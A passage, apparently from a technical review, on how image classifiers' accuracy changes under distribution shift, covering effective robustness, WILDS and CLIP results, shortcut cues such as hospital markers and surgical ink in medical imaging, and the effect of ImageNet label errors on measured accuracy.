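| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Training on less data or for a shorter time usually moved a model along the line, not away from it.

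The fits use a transformed scale because a straight line can go below 0% or above 100%, while accuracy cannot. The probit transform Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the point that has that share of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Near 100%, a gain of one point removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

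The results on ImageNetV2 show why this helps. On ordinary axes, Recht and colleagues fitted the line 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. For a model based on Fisher vectors, a method older than AlexNet, which scored 35.1% on the original test set, it predicts 18.8% on the new pictures, but the model scored 24.1%. A line on probit axes through only AlexNet and the most accurate model is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = 0.94\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original}) - 0.305$$

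It predicts 25.3% for the Fisher vector model. For ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50, it predicts 66.7%, and the actual score was 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

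$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

The transformed accuracy is linear in s for each test set, so the transformed accuracies on any two test sets are linearly related. Harder pictures lower the accuracy of all the classifiers together. The model works only if one number describes each classifier's skill. If one classifier relied on the bird and another on the background, they could have equal accuracy on the original pictures and very different accuracy on new ones.

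### How to compute effective robustness

Because better models tend to do better everywhere, a high score on shifted data may only reflect a high score on the original data. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies on the original and shifted test sets, and β is the accuracy on the shifted set that the line predicts for ordinary models. The line is fit with the logit transform, which has nearly the same effect as the probit.

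They illustrate the idea with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the original data and 75% on the shifted data, and model B scores 90% and 76%. If the shifted data were ImageNetV2, the probit line above would predict 68.7% for A and 81.6% for B. A's effective robustness would then be 75 − 68.7 = 6.3 points and B's would be 76 − 81.6 = −5.6 points, although B is more accurate on both test sets.

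Effective robustness depends on the fitted line, especially beyond the range of the models used to fit it. The line on ordinary axes predicts 79.7% for model B, which would change its effective robustness to −3.7. This two-point difference is as large as many real effects. Among 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that the accurate ones with positive effective robustness had mostly trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. But more data did not always help, since a network trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23.

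A model can gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate. Training networks to resist adversarial examples gave them an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of similar video frames, but ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than those trained normally. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the change in accuracy on shifted data.

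### Error rates on WILDS

WILDS is a collection of datasets in which training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. FMoW, for example, contains satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples for detecting tumours, and its test samples come from a hospital that is not represented in the training data. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models that Li and colleagues trained from scratch in their study of generative classifiers.

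| Training method | Camelyon17, original | Camelyon17, new hospital | FMoW, original | FMoW, later years, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 51.1 | 27.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 90.5 | 66.3 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 88.1 | 65.8 | 52.1 | 31.8 |
| Generative classifier | 98.3 | 90.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice both use a first network's errors to choose which examples to emphasize when training a second network. The methods improved results in FMoW's worst region but not on Camelyon17.

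The FMoW figures don't show how much accuracy falls with the passage of time alone, because the original accuracy is an average over all regions and the shifted accuracy covers only the worst one. WILDS also includes a text dataset, CivilComments, on which the same team's ordinary classifier is 90.6% accurate on average and 53.3% accurate in the worst group. That gap comes entirely from measuring accuracy separately for each combination of demographic group and class, since the test data don't come from a new source.

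On CivilComments and the celebrity photographs, generative classifiers were more accurate on data from the new source than ordinary models with the same accuracy on data from the training source. On FMoW and Waterbirds, they followed the same trend as the other models but had higher accuracy on both kinds of data.

Camelyon17 results are noisy. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after they averaged ten training runs of each model. A single pair of scores is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

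### When better models do worse

On Camelyon17, original accuracy hardly predicts shifted accuracy. In other cases, models with higher original accuracy have lower shifted accuracy. Teney and colleagues (2023) showed that this negative relation appears on some real datasets when the models compared are sufficiently varied. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data together with nuisance features (features irrelevant to the class) can be enough to cause it. They also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's shifted error under these conditions. The mechanism resembles that in Puli and colleagues' linear model, which memorised exceptions in the training data using irrelevant inputs that did not help on new exceptions.

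Relying on a shortcut can reverse how two classifiers rank when the data come from a new source. In the Waterbirds example, the background-only classifier can be compared with one that uses only the bird and is right on 90% of pictures from either source. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the original pictures, the background-only classifier is more accurate on them, at 95% to 90%. If the background matches in half of the new pictures, its accuracy there is only 50%, and the ranking reverses. But if the background still matches in 92% of the new pictures, the background-only classifier remains more accurate, and the test doesn't reveal that it ignores the bird.

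Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks are like the 92% case. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line. They conclude that such benchmarks do not test what their makers intended, and that a good score on them is little evidence that a classifier avoids shortcuts. *Spawrious* (2023) introduces another benchmark based on a similar criticism, that FMoW's test images come from later years but do not reverse a spurious correlation in the training data.

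It is reasonable to call a correlation non-spurious if it still holds in new data that represent every setting in which people will use the classifier. Even then, the classifier may misclassify people in a small group for whom the correlation fails.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in existing test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for the subset of those examples on which original and shifted accuracy are most negatively correlated. They checked each subset on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

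| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs and artwork, tested on sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| VLCS (objects from four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 (one of two new hospitals) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |

The correlation was 0.89 across all of the Terra Incognita test pictures, but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the pictures left out tended to show centred bobcats in daylight, like the training pictures.

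Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect does not simply pick difficult examples. Shortcuts are not the only possible cause of the negative correlation, however. In a task with two classes, a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, so a subset of mislabelled examples would also give a negative correlation. A subset with many toxic comments could do the same, because a model that rarely predicts "toxic" can still have high average accuracy on CivilComments. For a set of chest X-rays, the researchers found almost the same class proportions in the subset as in the full test set, so class proportions are unlikely to explain the negative correlation there.

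### How robust CLIP-type models are

Models like CLIP can classify a picture without training on ImageNet's labels, by choosing the class name that best matches the picture. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it reported accuracies on several shifted versions of ImageNet that were far above those of ordinary models with similar accuracy on the original ImageNet. Researchers disagree about how much protection against shortcuts these results show.

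CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's pictures, so it has no advantage on ImageNet to lose when it is tested on ImageNetV2, as an ordinary model does. In the OODSelect study, vision-language models used in this way showed no reversal on the selected subsets, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 across five datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The original and selected examples may both have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public.

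Fang and colleagues compared models trained with and without language in 2022 and concluded that the variety of the training pictures may explain more than the captions do. This fits the earlier finding that larger and more varied training sets gave the most effective robustness. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises a similar possibility, that scores for methods of adapting pretrained models to new data might be rising only because pretraining has improved. It also finds that a test picture's similarity to the pretraining data has only a limited effect on accuracy in that setting.

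Wang, Lin and colleagues published a more direct test, CounterAnimal, in 2024. They sorted natural photographs of animals by background and compared a common setting for each species with an unusual one, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models of many sizes, trained on different data, were clearly less accurate in the unusual settings. ImageNet models lost less accuracy. Among CLIP models, the drop was smaller for larger models and for those trained on better data.

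These results show that CLIP models also depend on backgrounds, but they don't compare CLIP fairly with ImageNet models. The researchers chose the pairs of backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed most, which probably favored other kinds of model. ImageNet-A, an older test set, has the opposite bias because its makers kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models. A fair comparison needs pictures chosen without using any of the models being tested.

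While correcting ImageNet's labels, Volkov and colleagues marked pictures that show a toy, drawing or other imitation of an object, and pictures in which the object can be identified only by reading text. The table gives the accuracy of recent models, in per cent, on pictures with a single valid label.

| Model | All such pictures | Imitations | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 75.6 | 87.3 |
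| Gemma 4 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.7 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
| EVA-02 | 91.5 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| DINOv3 | 89.0 | 81.7 | 90.1 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8 | 79.0 | 82.0 |

EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, lost almost 10 points of accuracy on imitations. SigLIP2-g, a successor to CLIP's approach, lost about 4, and GPT-5.4 lost about 2. These three models stay in the same order when their scores are converted to the probit scale, so their starting accuracies do not fully explain the differences. With only 410 imitations, each score has a standard error of up to about two points, so GPT-5.4's loss may be due to chance. EVA-02 lost more than GPT-5.4 but was still the most accurate model on imitations.

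### Other causes of a drop in accuracy

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives every test picture a confusion score based on a model's predicted probabilities. Shifted test sets contained more pictures with high scores, and this was a major source of their lower accuracy. A confusing picture may contain a misleading cue, such as a sea background that suggests a ship. It may also be blurred or show only part of the object, which would hurt a classifier that uses no shortcut too.

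Wrong labels can add to the apparent drop. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 pictures and 293 of CounterAnimal's 13,334 are mislabelled. New subclasses can also cause a drop. A network trained to recognise dogs from pictures of terriers and spaniels may fail on huskies, even if it ignores the background, because its training data included none. Recht and colleagues tried to prevent this by matching the search terms within each class and the years in which people had uploaded the pictures, since objects such as mobile phones had changed a lot in a decade.

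Comparing groups within the new data narrows the possible causes of a drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls only for photographs without the usual background, the background is a likely cause. But a polar bear on grass may also be in a zoo, closer to the camera or partly behind a fence. To separate these explanations, researchers have to match the photographs on such details or use edited pictures in which only the background changes.

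## Evidence from hospitals

In medical images, the scanner's contrast, the lettering a technician adds and the patient's position can all correlate with a diagnosis without being signs of disease. Several teams have measured how much classifiers rely on such incidental cues in real clinical data.

### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained CNNs on chest X-rays from American hospitals. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The rate was 1.2% for the 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% for the 3,807 from Indiana University's network.

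The table lists each model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

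The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but a much lower one on either hospital alone. Recognising the hospital helps a great deal in the pooled data, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

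The model's AUC fell from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 at Indiana, but this seems to be more because the pooled test exaggerated the model's skill than because the move to a new hospital reduced it. The model's Indiana score was the best of the three models' and slightly above its own score at Mount Sinai alone. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the model's true AUC there could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

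The exaggeration is clearer in the false alarms. The researchers chose a threshold for each test set that caught 95% of its pneumonia cases. With these thresholds, the model trained on both sources wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled set, 55% at Mount Sinai, and 77% at both NIH and Indiana.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side helped, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own. A pneumonia classifier could therefore use the same information, though this result doesn't show that it does. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied from group to group.

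| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The classifiers did better on new X-rays from the same two hospitals the more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, which is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a cue. All four unequal groups also gave lower scores at Indiana than the equal group, but the margins of error there are about 0.09 and overlap.

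Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 classifiers that used markers and posture

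Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources also separated positive from negative images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, hoping that its positive and negative images would be more alike.

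DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same dataset, but AUCs of only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Their advantage over guessing had fallen by about half. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so mismatched labels are a less likely explanation.

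Heatmaps of the pixels most important to the network's output sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows and the corners of the image. The team then edited individual X-rays. The table shows the network's estimated probability of COVID-19, calculated from the reported outputs.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray given the side marker from a positive one | 0.0001% | 50% |
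| Positive X-ray given the side marker from a negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray with the shoulders moved to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

Each edit shifted the output more than did at least 996 of 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size. The network therefore responded to markers and posture, but only the first edit came close to changing its answer. These are single examples, so they don't show how many patients such cues would affect.

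DeGrave and colleagues also warn that data from a new hospital can contain the same shortcuts as the training data. In both of their datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and positive and negative images showed the same difference in posture. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That may be right, but they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed.

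Some cues affect the whole image, so they can't be removed by erasing a marker. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. In a partial-input test described in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, Sadre and colleagues found that models trained on X-rays with the lungs removed were about as accurate as models trained on the lungs alone. The removed area still shows the outline of the lungs, but the result is hard to explain if a classifier needs to see diseased tissue.

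### Ink and rulers in skin images

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with purple surgical ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how this ink affects a CNN approved in Europe as a medical device, using images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles without ink and 45.8% with ink, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58.

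Cropping out the ink reduced the false alarms to 3, fewer than in the images that never had ink. Something else around the moles may also have caused errors, or the network may be more accurate when a mole fills more of the frame.

In a 2018 commentary, Narla and colleagues at Stanford reported that their skin classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler, and that images with rulers were more often malignant in their data. They observed this first-hand but did not test it in a controlled experiment. Their commentary appears to be the source of the popular story that skin classifiers diagnose cancer from the rulers in photographs. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) credits the ruler finding to Winkler and colleagues, whose controlled experiment was about ink.

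### Patients hidden inside a class

Patients with the same diagnosis can look quite different on an image. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for such unrecognised subgroups. Their main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain. A radiologist who reviewed a classifier's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

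The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80% did. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, who are the untreated patients most in need of a diagnosis. The overall AUC was 0.87.

These figures do not prove that the classifier relied on drains, because patients with drains might also have had larger or more accurately labeled pneumothoraces. Part of the gap may also come from the choice of comparison cases. If both subgroups had been compared with the same X-rays of other patients, the overall AUC would be about 0.91, which differs from the reported value. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance also fell on two chest X-ray collections after the researchers excluded images with drains, but the remaining cases may have been harder to classify. Erasing the drain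 from an image and leaving the lung unchanged would be a better test.

Classifiers can also do badly on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. A hip-fracture classifier detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Fractures there made up 13% of the total but about 7 of the 12 that the classifier missed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute such gaps to the subgroup's rarity and subtle appearance.

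The team also tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering the classifier's internal features. Among pneumothorax cases, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. The same method found little on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands.

### How much each method proves

The table ranks the methods by how strongly they show that a particular cue influences a classifier.

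| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the cue in an image (ink, side markers) | This classifier responds to the cue | How often the cue misleads it in practice |
| Varying the cue's link to the disease in the training data (pneumonia rates) | Training makes use of the cue | Which part of the image reveals it |
| Comparing subgroups (chest drains) | Which patients the classifier fails | Whether the cue or another difference is responsible |
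| Testing at another hospital | How far performance falls there | The cause, and any shortcut that both hospitals share |
| Heatmaps | Where to look for a cue | Whether changing that area would change the diagnosis |

The first two methods are almost equally useful. Editing the input gives more direct evidence about a finished product, while varying the training data shows where the behaviour came from. For a hospital choosing software, however, a test on its own patients matters more than either, because it measures the errors the software would make there.

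### Current models and corrections

Large pretrained models have not removed the problem. In 2025, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten pathology foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of tissue images and then adapt to specific tasks. The features of all ten strongly reflected the medical centre that supplied the tissue. Biological differences outweighed differences between centres in only one model, and only slightly.

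Finding the affected patients is still difficult when nobody has recorded the cue. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the records available to developers often don't match the subgroups in which classifiers fail. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clustering a network's features may miss variations in image acquisition, because training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation. That may be true of some cues, but the pathology models clearly retained information about the medical centre.

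Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, sort examples into branches by whether they are easy or hard for a network. On Waterbirds, the method put 82% of landbirds pictured on water in the hard branches. In a skin-lesion dataset where coloured patches accompany benign lesions, it put only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch in the hard branches. A method that finds a planted cue can therefore work less well on clinical images.

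Few corrections are supported by evidence from new hospitals. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) provide some in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*. They trained a pneumonia classifier so that its predictions would not depend on whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. At an outside hospital, it performed better than classifiers trained in the ordinary way or with earlier corrections. This approach requires developers to know the cue and record it for the training images.

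Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in a 2024 study that corrections for demographic shortcuts made medical classifiers fairer on data from the original source, but often not on data from new sources. On Camelyon17, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training at the new hospital. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that small datasets contain too few exceptions to choose a method's settings reliably.

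Better data collection could prevent some shortcuts. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. This would have prevented the perfect match between source and diagnosis in the COVID-19 data, but it would not have been enough for the pneumonia data, because Mount Sinai and NIH each supplied both kinds of case at very different rates.

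### What a screening trial measures

Medical AI can still be useful. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. False alarms were no more common with AI support. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI-supported group, but chance could explain that difference.

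Given these percentages and groups of equal size, AI-supported screening found about 29% more cancers. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from fewer cancers appearing later. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike on average, so the difference in detection is due to how their mammograms were read. The trial measured the combined effect of the software, the rules for deciding how many radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists, who could overrule the software. It took place in Swedish clinics with their own equipment and patients.

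The mammography study could have had the same result whether the software recognised tumours or partly relied on a cue that often appears with them. Suppose a clinic used one scanner mainly for women at higher risk, and the software gave higher scores to images from that scanner. Radiologists would look harder at those women's mammograms and might find more cancers. This benefit would disappear at a clinic that used the same scanner for everyone. To detect such a cue, researchers would have to compare results by scanner or alter the images. The X-ray and skin studies looked for cues, but none measured whether patients fared better or worse.

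## What happens to error rates when people relabel the test set

Some of the errors researchers count are faults in the test labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports 797 pictures that appear both in ImageNet's training set and among the 50,000 validation pictures that researchers use as its test set, each with a different class in the two places. A ResNet-50 matched the test label for only 26.9% of these pictures. Reviewers had listed additional valid classes for some of them, and the network was right 80.1% of the time when scored against those lists.

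### How the wrong labels arose

ImageNet's makers collected pictures by searching the web for each class. Crowd workers then saw a picture with one proposed class and judged only whether that object was present, so they could not say that another class fit better. A picture found under "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence is therefore labeled only "ox", even though barn and fence are also ImageNet classes.

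Some classes have the wrong label on most or all of their images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that all the validation images labeled "canoe" show kayaks, for which ImageNet has no class. An animal expert who checked four classes from the weasel family found that 68% of the "mink" labels were correct, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret". Most images in the last class show domestic ferrets.

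The number of label errors therefore depends on how each class is defined. If the class "black-footed ferret" were renamed "domestic ferret", 80% of its labels would be right instead of 2%. The name also affects the accuracy of models that match pictures with text. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, recognised 48% of the "canoe" pictures under that name and 100% when the researchers changed the name to "kayak".

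### Relabelling from 2020 to 2022

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used the predictions of several models as candidate labels and asked people to judge them. Where all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without review. Their score, called ReaL accuracy, accepts any valid class:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\in L_i\right]$$

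Here L is the set of valid classes for a picture, and the bracketed term is 1 if the classifier's answer is in L and 0 otherwise. The best recent models predicted the new labels better than the original ones. The team also found that some of the progress on the original test came from overfitting to quirks of the labelling procedure.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues asked trained people to label each of 40,000 pictures from ImageNet and ImageNetV2 with every valid class. Their reviewers judged the predictions of about 70 models.

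Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 5,440 validation pictures on which a ResNet-50's predictions conflicted with the recorded class. Five crowd workers checked each one. For 2,916 pictures, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers agreed with the recorded class. Experts then examined 1,000 unflagged pictures and found faulty labels on 16% of them. Since 89% of the validation set was unflagged, this added about 14 percentage points to the 5.8%, for an estimated label error rate of roughly 20%.

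About half of that 20% are pictures whose recorded class is valid but incomplete. About 9% of pictures have a recorded class that is wrong, based on the experts' figures for both flagged and unflagged pictures.

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only the pictures on which their large vision transformer disagreed with the labels from Shankar and colleagues, 676 of about 20,000. A panel of five found that 298 of these were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was valid, the picture was ambiguous or the label was faulty. The model's measured accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. As Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of review favours the model, because nobody checks the pictures on which its answer matches a wrong label.

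The panel attributed 52 of the remaining 378 mistakes to spurious correlations. In one, the model answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer. These 52 mistakes amount to about one picture in 400, but the count is a poor measure of how often the model uses such cues, because in most ImageNet pictures they lead to the right class.

Assigning causes to individual mistakes is also unreliable. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that sorts errors into similar categories and applied it to 962 models. It labels an error a spurious correlation when the predicted class is absent but often appears alongside a class that is present. The program's labels matched the panel's on only seven of the panel's 52 cases, partly because it always assigns the mildest explanation that fits.

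### The full relabelling of 2026

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published new labels for the whole validation set. Seven annotators, trained by the team but mostly without expert knowledge of the classes, worked through groups of related classes. Before labelling a group, they studied its pictures and wrote a working definition of each class. For each picture, they could see OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes and boxes proposed by an object detector.

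The team had expected to settle the guidelines in advance but had to keep revising them. At first, annotators marked every object they could find. This made the labels depend on how hard each person looked, so the team changed the rule to mark only objects that stand out at first sight. When a class name did not fit its pictures, the team usually changed the name and kept the pictures. A stricter reading of the original names would have produced more errors.

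Annotators found several valid classes in 33.3% of the pictures and none in 3.8%. In a further 8.3%, they found at least one valid class but rejected the recorded one. Adding the 3.8% and 8.3%, the team estimated that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, not far from the 9% implied by the earlier expert review.

Estimates of the share of pictures with several valid classes vary more. Those from earlier relabelling efforts ranged from 11% to 22%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the exhaustive search they began with.

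The table gives error rates in per cent on the 48,114 pictures with at least one valid class.

| Model | Old labels | New labels | Relative fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.46 | 22.36 | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL | 29.05 | 22.96 | 21% |
| SigLIP2-g | 13.26 | 11.01 | 17% |
| DINOv3 | 13.51 | 12.31 | 9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 10.18 | 9.48 | 7% |
| EVA-02 | 8.67 | 8.62 | Under 1% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.54% to 77.64%, while EVA-02's rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. The models had not changed, so both increases came entirely from the scoring.

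The remaining gap also depends on how researchers convert a model's answer into a class. GPT-5.4 named the object in its own words, and a text-matching program then chose the nearest ImageNet class. In an earlier test on the old labels, GPT-4o scored 70.9% this way and 76.4% when its prompt listed all 1,000 classes. Some of GPT-5.4's 22% error rate may therefore come from the matching.

### Corrected labels and lenient scoring

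The new labels change the score by replacing wrong classes and by giving credit for any of several valid classes. An earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), makes it possible to separate these effects. The group relabelled 31,250 pictures from 625 classes, leaving out most of the wild animals that only experts can tell apart. For 2,972 pictures, the annotators rejected the recorded class and chose at least one other.

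The study reports how often each model was right under the old labels, under the new ones and under both. An answer that was right only under the old labels must match a class that the annotators rejected. The table splits each model's change in accuracy using these figures. The second and third columns are percentages of the 2,972 pictures, and the last three are percentage points across all 31,250.

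| Model | Repeated the rejected class | Gave a new valid class | Effect of replaced labels | Effect of lenient scoring | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 | 38 | 0.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| SigLIP2-g | 48 | 34 | −1.2 | +4.2 | +3.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 58 | 29 | −2.7 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 | 61 | 28 | −3.1 | +3.0 | −0.1 |

GPT-4o lost as many correct answers as it gained on the pictures whose labels were replaced, although according to the paper's abstract, multimodal models "benefit most from corrected labels". All of its improvement came from lenient scoring, which also counted every answer as right on the 1,345 pictures without a valid class. EVA-02's score barely changed because two effects of about three points each cancelled out. Near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook", which the study treats as the same class, make these figures slightly imprecise.

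The August study left out pictures without a valid class, so its scoring was less lenient. It includes no figure for how often GPT-5.4 repeated a rejected class. If GPT-5.4 did so as often as GPT-4o, about half a point of its 5.1-point gain came from replaced labels and the other 4.6 points from lenient scoring.

Lenient scoring is still the better measure for a picture with several objects, because the model is asked to name one but isn't told which of them the original search was for. Even with lenient scoring, GPT-5.4 scored about the same on pictures with several valid classes (77.2%) as on pictures with one (77.9%), probably because pictures with many objects are more cluttered.

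### Why ImageNet-trained models gain least

ImageNet's training and test labels came from nearly the same procedure. If many training pictures labelled "canoe" show kayaks, a classifier that answers "canoe" for a kayak lowers its training loss and scores well on the test. When a picture shows several objects, the classifier can also learn which one ImageNet's label usually names. These habits work much like shortcuts, and they stop helping once someone corrects the test labels.

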